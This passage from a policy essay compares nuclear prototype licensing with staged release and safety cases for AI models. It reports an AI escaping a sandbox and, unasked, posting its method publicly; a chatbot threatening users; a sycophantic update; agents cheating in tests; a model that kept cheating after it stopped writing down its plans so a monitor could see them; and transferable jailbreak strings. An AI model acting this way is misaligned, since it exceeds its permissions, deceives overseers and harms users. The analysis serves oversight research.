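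Kairos has also built a series of full-sized mock-ups without nuclear fuel. In Nuclear News' *Breaking ground on a new approach to construction*, the company's Edward Blandford says these are "not cheap" but can prevent more expensive delays later. This is a developer's own account of savings in construction. The mock-ups can't show how the reactor will behave in an accident.

The Department of Energy has moved faster with its Reactor Pilot Program. The department can authorise research and demonstration reactors itself, so they don't need an NRC licence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to bring at least three test reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026, and four met the deadline. Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026) notes that one of the four, Unity, belonged to a separate department scheme. Two more pilot programme reactors followed, one of which had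 not quite started by early December.

| Reactor and developer | First critical | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares | June 2026 | Zero-power test at Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | 18 June 2026 | Zero-power test in Utah |
| Unity, Deployable Energy | June 2026 | Further tests planned in Idaho in 2027 |
| Aalo-X, Aalo Atomics | 4 July 2026 | Sodium-cooled, at Idaho National Laboratory |
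| Groves, Oklo | 5 August 2026 | Cleared for unrestricted operation in November |
| Kaleidos, Radiant | Expected in December 2026 | Fuel half loaded in early December |

Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), who support the programme, see it as proof that private companies with government help can get from design to demonstration fastest. The programme did show that a small company can build a reactor and start it within about a year. But reaching criticality at zero power is only the first nuclear step in starting a reactor, and it provides hardly any evidence about cooling or accidents. When Valar got a test core critical at Los Alamos in late 2025, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute called it "one step of many" in *Valar Atomics Achieves First Criticality in DOE Pilot Program* (2025).

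Oklo, whose Aurora application the NRC had denied in 2022, went through several checks with Groves, a small test reactor in Texas. The department reviewed the company's readiness and authorised start-up in July, and the reactor became critical in August. According to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026), the department cleared the reactor's last hold point, a stage where work must stop until the authority allows it to continue, in November.

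Radiant's plan for Kaleidos is closer to a proper prototype test. World Nuclear News' *Kaleidos microreactor to start up at test bed 'in days'* (2026) describes a five-phase campaign that begins at zero power, goes on to 1 megawatt of heat, and ends with at least 150 hours at the full 3 megawatts without operator intervention. Radiant plans to sell the same design. The department built the test facility around EBR-II's old containment, so a strong building will surround the reactor in case the designers have missed something. But 150 hours is less than a week, which is too short to show how the fuel ages.

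ExchangeMonitor's *Valar Atomics becomes second company to have advanced unit reach criticality* (2026) reports that the Ward 250 test was the first of these start-ups outside a national laboratory. The site hardly matters at zero power, but it will matter more when developers run such reactors at high power for months.

### Staged release of AI models

AI developers often release models in roughly four stages. Their own staff use the model first, then selected partners, then a limited part of the public, and finally anyone who wants it. Not every model goes through all four, and the developer usually decides when to move on. (Governments have also restricted some releases, which is a separate matter.)

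Claude Mythos Preview went through the first two stages in early 2026. Before letting its staff use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether the model might act against the company's interests. In a later exercise, a researcher asked the model to break out of a closed computing environment and send a message. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on obscure public websites.

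In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to about a dozen large partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including one that was 27 years old. The partners could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals had similar tools. Anthropic said it didn't plan to release this model generally and would first test new safeguards on a less capable one, which it did later that month with Claude Opus 4.7. This resembles running a reactor at low power, because mistakes in the safeguards would do less damage on a weaker model.

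Limited public access revealed a different sort of problem in February 2023, when Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to people from a waiting list. In long conversations, the chatbot declared its love for one journalist and threatened other users. Microsoft found that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages, so testers who stuck to ordinary exchanges could easily have missed this behaviour. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft in effect imposed an operating limit by capping each conversation at five turns. It raised the cap over the following weeks as evidence came in, although nobody had set the criteria beforehand.

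OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of a developer explaining why it moved from one stage to the next. The company published the smallest version in February and larger ones in May and August. It published the largest in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then two graduate students had built and published a model of similar size. A developer can delay the spread of an ability only while no one else has it, a limit that owners of prototype reactors don't face.

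### Harm inside the laboratory

Unlike a reactor, which is least dangerous on its first day, an AI model may have nearly all its abilities as soon as training ends. A developer can still limit what the model can access, how many copies run and for how long. These limits are outside the model, however, and the Mythos exercise showed that a capable model can sometimes get past them.

Internal use is the safest stage for some risks and possibly the most dangerous for others. Staff are much less likely than strangers to ask for help with a crime. But they may let the model work on the company's code, including its safety tests and the software that trains the next model. A model that pursued aims of its own could do more damage there than in a customer's web browser. Thieves could also copy the weights before any public safeguard was in place. If the model speeds up research, as METR found that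 Anthropic's models do, it helps build its successor before anyone outside the company has examined it.

A licence that took effect only at public release would not cover training or internal use before then. California's 2025 law requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't need the state's approval for that use. Reactor operators need the regulator's permission before they load fuel. The equivalent for AI would be to require permission before staff first use a model for real work, and for the most capable models perhaps before training ends, since a model can also run programs during training.

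### What a few users can reveal

Suppose 1,000 partner employees each give a model 100 tasks a day for 30 days, 3 million tasks in all. If the model fails badly once in 10 million tasks, this stage has about a 26 per cent chance of revealing the failure. After general release, a billion tasks a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. A partner stage is therefore a good way to find common failures but is likely to miss rare ones.

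Partners also use a model differently from the public. Security engineers at a bank will probably learn a lot about its ability to find software flaws, but they won't ask it about a pathogen or confide in it late at night. Some failures appear only with large numbers of users or agents, so a trial with fifty companies running a few agents each can't show what happens when millions of agents trade with one another.

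Even when a trial produces a warning, the developer may not act on it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and approve of bad ideas. The company had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and the standard tests looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. More trial users wouldn't have helped, because the company was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. A licensing authority would have to check what a trial measures as well as how many users it includes.

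Partner access also creates new risks, because each organisation's employees, contractors and passwords give unauthorised people more ways to reach the model. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a few such people had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's outside contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating.

### Withdrawing access

AI that runs on the developer's own computers is easier to fix and shut down than a reactor. OpenAI could replace the flattering version of ChatGPT for everyone within days, while the owners of Fermi 1 needed years to repair one reactor. A reactor also needs cooling after shutdown because of decay heat, whereas a model stops as soon as the developer turns it off.

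Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already produced. If a partner had leaked the software flaws that Mythos Preview found, attackers could have used them even after Anthropic shut the model down. Withdrawal works best when each failure does little damage and somebody notices the problem early.

Withdrawing a system also gets harder once people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained about losing a chatbot they liked that the company brought it back for paying customers almost at once. A hospital or power company that had rebuilt its work around an AI agent would have a much stronger reason to object. To keep withdrawal possible, a regulator would have to require early users to maintain another way of doing the work.

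### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, limit who uses them, or see what people do with them. Other people can also remove the model's safeguards. In 2023, researchers showed they could remove the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A regulator therefore couldn't enforce any later condition of a prototype licence after the weights were published.

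Releasing a model's weights to selected people is hardly safer than releasing them to everyone. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly online. A developer can't undo such a leak, whereas it can cut off partners who only use the model on its computers.

A developer can still publish small versions of a model first and watch what people do with them, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Each release is irreversible, but the early ones make less capability available. This works only if people can foresee the dangers of the larger versions from the smaller ones, and abilities don't always grow smoothly with size.

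A developer can also test the worst case before publishing a model's weights. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below the company's High threshold. This is the right test for a licence because anyone with the weights can do the same. But outsiders will also have years to try, and will have better methods than the developer had. A period of use on the developer's own computers can reveal how the original model fails, but it can't replace a test of modified versions.

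### What an AI prototype licence would have to specify

To license a new kind of agent that keeps learning as it works, the regulator would first have to define the licensed system as a particular set of weights with particular tools and safeguards. It would also have to say which changes send the developer back to an earlier stage. A reactor core eventually reaches a settled state that engineers can test, but an agent that keeps learning may never reach one. The developer would probably have to freeze the agent's weights during each stage, then repeat the main tests after every permitted round of learning.

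The licence would have to begin with internal use. It could require the developer to keep the agent on a closed network, without access to its own safety tests or training code, and to protect the weights against theft. Each restriction would need a written test for lifting it. For instance, the agent might be allowed to send messages outside the network only after independent testers had spent a fixed number of hours trying and failing to make it misuse that access.

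The size of each stage should depend on how much harm society could tolerate if the evidence turned out to be misleading. After 3 million tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three still allows for up to 300 serious failures in the next 300 million. A regulator could reasonably accept that if a serious failure means a lost file or a wrong payment that somebody can reverse. If it means a death, the next stage should be much smaller. Where one failure could be a catastrophe, the evidence has to come from tests and analysis rather than from staged release.

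The regulator should also name the events that end a stage automatically, decide who can order a shutdown, and make the developer practise one. It would need access to the records of failures and near misses, because a developer that wants to reach the next stage has a reason to interpret them generously. It should decide separately whether the developer may publish the weights, since none of these rules would apply afterwards.

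The length of the trial might be the hardest thing to set. Five years of restricted operation is a tolerable share of a reactor's life, but a leading AI model would lose most of its commercial value in a year-long trial. A regulator could count tasks instead of months, because a popular system can complete millions of them in a day. But counting tasks doesn't help with harms that take time to appear, such as users losing the skill to check the system's work.

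## What carries over when the architecture changes

A developer that can't run a long trial will want credit for an older system's record instead. Section 50.43(e) allows this for reactors, because it accepts "experience" as one kind of evidence, including experience from another plant. Whether an applicant deserves the credit depends on why the older system worked or failed. Twenty years of records from water-cooled plants will help predict how often a pump's electric motor breaks down in a sodium-cooled plant, because the motor never touches the coolant. The records are much less useful for predicting failures in the pump's seals, because the seals are exposed to the coolant.

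AI models are harder to divide into separate parts. Nearly everything a model does depends on the same weights, and retraining can change all of them at once. The software around the model, such as its permissions and its off switch, is easier to separate, like the pump motor, so evidence about it is more likely to carry over.

### Reactor designs that another agency has approved

An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to create a faster route to a commercial licence for reactor designs that have already run without trouble, for example in a test reactor authorised by the Department of Energy. It also told the NRC to review only the risks from the new commercial use, not those that the Department of Energy or the Department of War had already addressed.

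In April 2026 the NRC proposed adding such an authorisation, backed by successful testing, as a third option in section 50.43(e), alongside the ordinary evidence and the prototype plant. It expected to build on another department's reviews of the same subject rather than repeat them, though it couldn't estimate the savings.

According to Facemire's *New Regulatory Frameworks* (2026), the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the nuclear industry, asked that the scope and depth of a review depend on what the earlier authorisation covered, so that reviewers could concentrate on material differences between a test reactor and its commercial successor. For example, if the test reactor ran at 1 megawatt in a desert and the commercial one will run at 10 megawatts beside a factory, the NRC could accept the earlier measurements of the fuel's properties. It would have to reassess the decay heat,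 which would be about ten times greater, and the floods, earthquakes and neighbours at the new site.

The anti-nuclear groups Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026) and 11 other organisations asked the NRC in joint comments to withdraw the proposal. They objected that a design would qualify once it had been shown that it could "function safely", a phrase the NRC hadn't defined or related to the legal standard of adequate protection. They also thought the NRC would accept, without checking, findings from a department that promotes nuclear power. Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) mentions wider criticism that the president's orders were reducing the NRC's independence.

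The groups also argued that the Department of Energy's pilot programme is itself unlawful. The 1974 act gives the NRC authority over demonstration reactors operated to show that a design is suitable for commercial use, and the department advertises its programme as a way to "fast-track commercial licensing".

The final rule of October 2026 partly resolves this. The NRC moved the new option from 50.43(e) to 50.43(f), making an earlier authorisation a way to meet the conditions of 50.43(e) rather than an alternative to them. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the agency received 136 comment submissions and clarified in response that applicants remain responsible for meeting every legal requirement. In *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, the law firm Hogan Lovells had already interpreted the proposal to mean that an earlier authorisation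 would not replace the NRC's own review.

The NRC has since issued a guide to the new route. Beveridge & Diamond's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the draft was meant for whole reactor designs or major portions of them. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) reports that the final guide took effect on 23 November, is voluntary, and covers only selected areas of safety. The rule itself takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. The NRC had expected to publish it in late October, but its November notice described publication as still under way, so the rule was probably not yet in force in early December.

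The rule's effect will depend largely on how much testing the NRC considers enough. Some of the reactors that started up in 2026 had run only at practically zero power. If the NRC gives credit only for what such a run can confirm, the rule will save some duplicate work with little downside. Treating the Department of Energy's authorisation as a verdict on the whole design would be a mistake, because the department may reasonably accept a risk for a few weeks of testing that the NRC shouldn't accept for decades of commercial operation, even if both agencies agree on every calculation.

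### Changing a plant that already has a licence

Owners replace equipment and rewrite procedures throughout a plant's life, and the NRC couldn't review every change. Section 50.59 of the reactor rules lets an owner make a change without the NRC's prior approval if it meets eight criteria and doesn't alter the plant's technical specifications (operating limits attached to the licence).

Under four of the criteria, the change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or harm of any accident or equipment failure already in the safety analysis. Under the other four, it must not make possible a new type of accident, make possible an equipment failure with a new kind of result, take a barrier such as the fuel cladding beyond its design limit, or depart from the method of analysis in the plant's safety report. If the change fails any of the eight criteria, the owner needs a licence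 amendment. Otherwise the owner records its reasoning and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

Under industry guidance that the NRC accepts, an increase in an accident's calculated dose counts as minimal if it uses no more than a tenth of the remaining margin. If the calculated dose is 5 rem and the limit is 25 rem, the owner may add up to 2 rem. The next change starts from 7 rem and may add up to 1.8 rem. Ten such changes would take the dose to about 18 rem, though for many accidents a lower guideline would stop the increase sooner.

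Part 53 has its own version of the rule, which also lets companies with an approved standard design, or a licence to manufacture reactors, change the design without prior NRC approval. Facemire welcomes this addition.

The best-known failure of a change under section 50.59 happened at San Onofre in California. Southern California Edison replaced the plant's steam generators, large vessels in which hot water from the reactor passes through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water. The new ones had more tubes and a different internal structure, but Edison concluded that the replacement itself didn't need a licence amendment. In January 2012, after less than a year of use, a tube in one reactor's new generators leaked. Many other tubes had worn badly from vibrating against each other. The manufacturer's computer code had greatly underestimated how fast steam would flow between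 them. Very little radioactive material escaped, but the plant never restarted.

A full NRC review might not have found the error, since the reviewers could have trusted the same code. But the case shows how hard it is for an owner to tell a replacement from a new design when both do the same job. The owner also has a strong commercial reason to call a new design a replacement.

An AI regulator could adapt the criteria about new types of accident and methods of analysis. Under them, a developer that changed its architecture would need new approval if the new model could fail in a new way or if the old tests no longer measured what they used to, even if no known failure had become more likely.

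### Similar models and changes planned in advance

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI waives the independent outside evaluations it otherwise expects if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, and the new model has to satisfy three conditions. First, the developer must not be able to reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about. Second, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks. Third, there must be no known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

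The Code names architecture explicitly, so a developer can't rely on low benchmark scores alone. A model with the same scores but unreadable reasoning should fail the third condition, because its developer would have lost a way of catching misbehaviour. The condition is weak because it covers only "known" differences. A developer that has barely studied its new architecture will know of few, and the developer makes the first judgement itself.

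The Code does guard against long chains of comparison, in which each item resembles the one before it but the last may be nothing like the first. American regulators clear many medical devices for being substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which may itself have qualified in the same way. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one artificial hip back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The manufacturer recalled the hip in 2010, after about one patient in eight needed a replacement within five years. Under the EU Code, a reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code came out, so a developer can't keep extending the chain.

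The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has another method for devices that use AI, which is to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Congress confirmed this authority in 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and how the changes could affect safety, separately and together. A later change that stays within the plan doesn't require a new application.

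Suppose a program looks for signs of heart disease in ultrasound images. The manufacturer might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new brands of scanner, and to release each version only if it still detects at least 90 per cent of the diseased hearts in a fixed set of test images. Using the program to diagnose lung disease would fall outside the plan.

This is a good model for AI systems that change often, but it depends on the device having one job with answers that doctors can check. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and a developer can't predict everything that retraining will change. An AI regulator could still approve narrow plans, such as updating a filter to block newly discovered attacks. Such a plan can't sensibly cover a new architecture, because the developer would have to specify the tests before knowing how the system fails.

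### How well older models predict newer ones

Older models are a better guide to a newer one's abilities than to its conduct. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared about 100 public language models in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) and found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in their test scores. They could predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its results on simpler tests. But the models were all of broadly the same kind, so the result doesn't show that the pattern would hold for a different architecture.

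Even current models vary widely in how they behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated in 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 per cent |
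| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 per cent |

A regulator who had judged Gemini 4 Neon by Gemini 3.8 Flash would have expected nearly eight times as much cheating as Gray Swan found. This comparison is weak because Google builds its Flash models to be fast and cheap, so the gap may reflect size or purpose more than any change between generations. A fair test would compare successive models of similar size, built for similar work, in the same scenarios. The spread across all five models in the table is more informative. As far as outsiders can tell, they are all large language models of the same general type, yet the worst cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. A shared architecture evidently isn't enough to make one model's good conduct evidence about another's.

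The way testers count cheating also affects comparisons. In its tests, the AI Security Institute counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules forbid. Another language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and labels the violations. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some. A monitor would probably miss more if the agent's reasoning were unreadable, so a new model could appear to cheat less than its predecessor only because its violations were harder to detect.

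Known weaknesses often carry over between similar models. Zou, Wang and colleagues used small public models to find strings of text that made those models answer forbidden questions (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023). The same strings worked on about 88 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 54 per cent to GPT-4, but only 2 per cent to Claude 2. In image recognition, Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk found that altered images that fool one type of network often don't fool a network with a different architecture (*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, 2021).

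A regulator should require a new system to be tested against all the attacks that worked on older ones, because these tests take little effort and may expose an old flaw. Passing is only slight evidence that the system is secure, because a new architecture may resist the old attacks and still have weaknesses that nobody has looked for.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965. They help when a system changes because they require the developer to write down why each piece of evidence matters.

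A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the agent can't send money without a person's approval". The evidence might be a log of 10,000 failed attempts to make it send money without approval. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. It might be that the bank's own software requires the approval, that the agent can't alter this software, and that the testers tried every route to it. If the developer later gives the agent a new route, the argument no longer holds, even though the log is still accurate and the claim hasn't changed.

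*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four main arguments that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards would stop it even if it tried (control), or that it could cause a catastrophe but won't (trustworthiness). The developer can also rely on the judgement of AI advisers that it has good reason to trust (deference). *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that a safety case should state its scope, meaning which system and which use it covers. Without a stated scope, nobody could tell when a change had made the case out of date.

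Safety engineers have criticised this work. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. They note that one published template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. In their view, AI cases also focus too much on the moment of release. Engineers in other industries start a safety case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system retires. They trust an aircraft because of careful decisions throughout its development as well as successful tests.

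On this view, a developer should consider the dangers of a new architecture before building it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of models that perform better but whose reasoning is harder to follow. Managers could then decide whether the extra performance was worth losing a safeguard, whereas a developer that waited until release to write its safety case would already have paid to build the model.

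The comparison with aircraft is a little unfair to AI developers, who often can't tell how a change in training will affect behaviour until they test the result. Records of careful development are therefore weaker evidence for AI systems than for aircraft, and weaker still for a new architecture. They would at least show a regulator which alternatives the developer considered and which warnings it dismissed.

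A more basic worry is that people write safety cases to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They missed the danger that fuel could reach a hot pipe. The fuel probably came from the in-flight refuelling system, which was added to the design later. The aircraft's long record had made people less careful about it, even though its design had changed.

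Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also thinks safety cases would distort developers' judgement and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case involves gathering evidence of risk throughout development. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. Even so, paying a separate team to attack the developer's argument seems worthwhile for a new architecture, where the developer is most likely to have overlooked something.

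### A worked change of architecture

Suppose a developer has a licence for an agent that does office work for companies. Its weights are fixed, and it reasons in ordinary English that a monitor reads. The developer then replaces it with a model that keeps learning from its work and reasons in strings of numbers that nobody can read. The table covers the main claims in the old safety case.

| Claim | Support in the old case | After the change |
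|---|---|---|
| The agent can't make a payment without a person's approval | The bank's software enforces this | Survives, if the agent still can't reach that software |
| The developer can cut off any customer | The agent runs on the developer's computers | Survives |
| The agent can't help a novice make a pathogen | Capability tests on the final weights | Needs new tests, repeated as it learns |
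| Restoring an earlier version removes a fault | Practice runs with fixed versions | Needs new tests |
| The agent rarely sabotages its work | 300,000 test runs without sabotage | Needs new tests now, and loses their support as it learns |
| The monitor catches most attempts at sabotage | Trials in which it read the agent's reasoning | Loses its support |
| Every customer uses the version that testers examined | The weights never change | False |

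The claims that carry over concern equipment outside the model. Even these need rechecking if the new agent is more capable, because it may find a way around the bank's software. The person who approves payments may also have relied on the old agent's written reasoning to decide which ones were legitimate.

By the rule of three, 300,000 clean runs put the old agent's rate of sabotage below about 1 in 100,000 tasks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a monitor caught 95 per cent of a model's cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the model's actions. If those figures applied here, the old agent would get away with sabotage in at most about 1 task in 2 million. The new model's reasoning can't be read, so its limit would be about 1 in 250,000, eight times higher. This rough calculation assumes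 that the new model also completes 300,000 clean runs.

That assumption fails if the agent keeps learning, because every update produces weights that haven't passed the runs. At $1 per run, repeating all 300,000 runs after every nightly update would cost about $110 million a year. If each customer's copy learns separately, the developer would have to pay that for every customer.

The two changes are also worse together than apart. A fixed model with unreadable reasoning would need a new monitor and one large round of tests. A model that kept learning but wrote out its reasoning would need frequent tests, but the monitor might detect when its behaviour began to change. With both changes, the developer loses the monitor just when the agent's behaviour is most likely to drift from its test results. The agent might even learn to avoid detection if some actions get blocked and similar ones don't.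 In a similar case, a model that Baker and colleagues penalised in training for writing down plans to cheat often kept cheating but stopped writing down the plans.

The developer could recover some of the lost support by keeping the weights fixed and letting the agent learn only by adding to a file of written notes, which people could read, test and delete. Each customer would then use the same tested weights, and the developer could restore an earlier version by restoring an earlier file. The regulator could approve a change plan for the notes, as the FDA does for devices, with limits on what the notes may contain. The agent would probably learn more slowly, and its reasoning would still be unreadable, so the regulator would have good reason to give it fewer permissions than the old agent had.

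## The record of reactor licensing and the dispute over copying it

Somebody has to gather and pay for all this evidence, and a regulator has to find time to check it. Supporters of AI licensing often see reactor licensing as a model, while opponents see it as a warning. Both sides can find support in the review of one small American reactor.

### What the NuScale review cost and found

The Oregon company NuScale designed a small reactor in which ordinary water circulates without pumps. A plant would have up to 12 of these reactors in a shared pool, each producing about 50 megawatts of electricity. The plant's safety systems would work without electric power.

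NuScale applied on 31 December 2016 for certification, the NRC's approval of a standard design that others can build. The agency published its final safety evaluation in August 2020, on its original 42-month schedule according to NRC (2020). But the certification took effect only in February 2023, according to the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), more than six years after the company applied. The application ran to 12,000 pages, and the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* adds that auditors had access to more than 2 million pages of supporting documents.

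NuScale says it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of work developing the information for its application. The regulator's fees are a much smaller part of the expense. The NRC spent an average of about 179,000 staff hours on each of six design certifications, which would cost $57 million at its 2024 rate of $317 an hour. NuScale would have needed much of the $500 million of design work and testing anyway, to find out whether its reactor worked. Delay can cost more than fees, since a company that spends $100 million a year while it waits would spend $57 million in about seven months.

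NuScale caused some of the work itself. In the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff’s Review* (2022), the staff complain that the company applied before it had finished designing its pipes or testing its emergency valves, then kept changing the design. They tracked 29 "highly challenging issues", some of which were gaps in the paperwork rather than safety flaws. They also criticise their own review, in which specialists assessed separate chapters without always knowing how much each one mattered to the plant's overall risk, so some spent too long on minor points.

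The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) describes the most serious technical problems.

| Problem | What happened during the review | What remained open in July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling valves | Tests led NuScale to modify them | Whether they would still work after long service |
| Water without boron | NuScale changed the design after the committee raised concerns | How operators could recover safely from some accidents |
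| Steam generator tubes | Nobody could show that they would withstand unstable flow | The whole tube design, which the staff proposed to leave out of the certification |

The boron problem is the most instructive. Boron dissolved in the cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. When the water boils, the boron stays behind, so the steam condenses into almost pure water, which collects in the space around the core. If something pushes that water into the core, the chain reaction could restart quickly and damage the fuel. NuScale changed the design to keep the boron mixed in. But once the emergency cooling valves open, the water level drops too low for the change to work, and an operator trying to help could send the almost pure water into the core.

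NuScale's risk assessment omitted these sequences. The calculated risk was far below the NRC's safety goals, but the committee wrote that nobody could yet validate such a low figure with confidence. The completeness problem arose here even in a reactor that uses ordinary water and fairly ordinary fuel. The committee still supported certification, and noted that some uncertainty about the steam generators would remain until somebody built and operated one.

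It's hard to say how many accidents the review prevented, since nobody has built the 50-megawatt design. NuScale's own tests exposed the valve problem, and the company might have run those tests even without a regulator. The boron problem is better evidence for outside review, because the committee and the NRC's staff still disagreed in 2020 about whether the risk assessment needed to include it.

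Licensing can also miss safety problems. The NRC licensed the second reactor at Three Mile Island in February 1978, and part of its core melted 13 months later.

### How much regulation added to construction costs

Reactor licensing slowed down well before that accident. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders et al., 2026) reports that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The licensing and inspection workload grew sixfold during the 1960s, while the staff grew by half. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to get from construction permit to operating licence, and the second took about 13 years, from 1974 to 1987.

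Estimates of regulation's share of the extra cost vary widely. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of an American plant after inflation. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues broke the costs down item by item in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020) and found that "soft" factors such as supervising workers contributed over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

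These accounts overlap more than they seem to, because a rule that changes halfway through construction creates a lot of supervision and rework. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016) that costs fell in South Korea, where builders repeated standard designs under steadier rules. So safety regulation doesn't have to make each plant more expensive than the last, though unstable regulation may well.

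Licensing reforms can also backfire. The NRC introduced a combined construction and operating licence so that owners wouldn't finish a plant and then have to alter it. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia were the first to use it. Longstreth and colleagues count 180 small design changes needed during construction, and each had to go through the NRC's amendment process. An AI licence that specified a model in great detail would have the same drawback, since developers often change a model's safeguards after they see how people use it.

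### The May 2025 order

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), which promotes advanced reactors, warned that long reviews could threaten the new designs. Reviews of large water-cooled reactors had often taken five years or more. The Alliance accepted that the complexity of those plants and the applicants' own business needs explained some of the time, but it expected reviews of smaller, simpler reactors to be shorter.

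President Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025. He accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against remote risks while ignoring the risks of other energy sources. The order gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on building and operating a new reactor, and 12 months to decide on keeping an old one running. It also gave the agency 18 months to finish a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and called for staff cuts outside reactor licensing.

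Fee caps enforce the deadlines. The NRC bills applicants by the hour, so a slow review used to bring in more money. The agency's *Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets a fixed cap on what it can charge. This removes the incentive to work slowly, but it may create another bad incentive if reviewers who find a serious problem late in a review can no longer bill for the time they need to examine it.

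More than 25 sets of rule changes followed. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes one of them, a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing. Newsroom America reports that a rule of 30 October 2026 is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

Reviews have become faster, though some of the speedup began before the order. The NRC completed the technical review for TerraPower's construction permit in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months less than planned. In May 2025 it approved a larger, 77-megawatt version of the NuScale reactor, in less than two years and for less money than expected, according to POWER Magazine. Neither is a fair comparison with the first NuScale review, because a construction permit requires only a preliminary design, and the staff already knew the technology by the second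 NuScale review.

NuScale had regulatory approval but still lost the customer for its first planned American plant. A group of utilities based in Utah cancelled the project in November 2023, after the expected price of the plant's electricity had risen by more than half.

### Needless delay or lost independence

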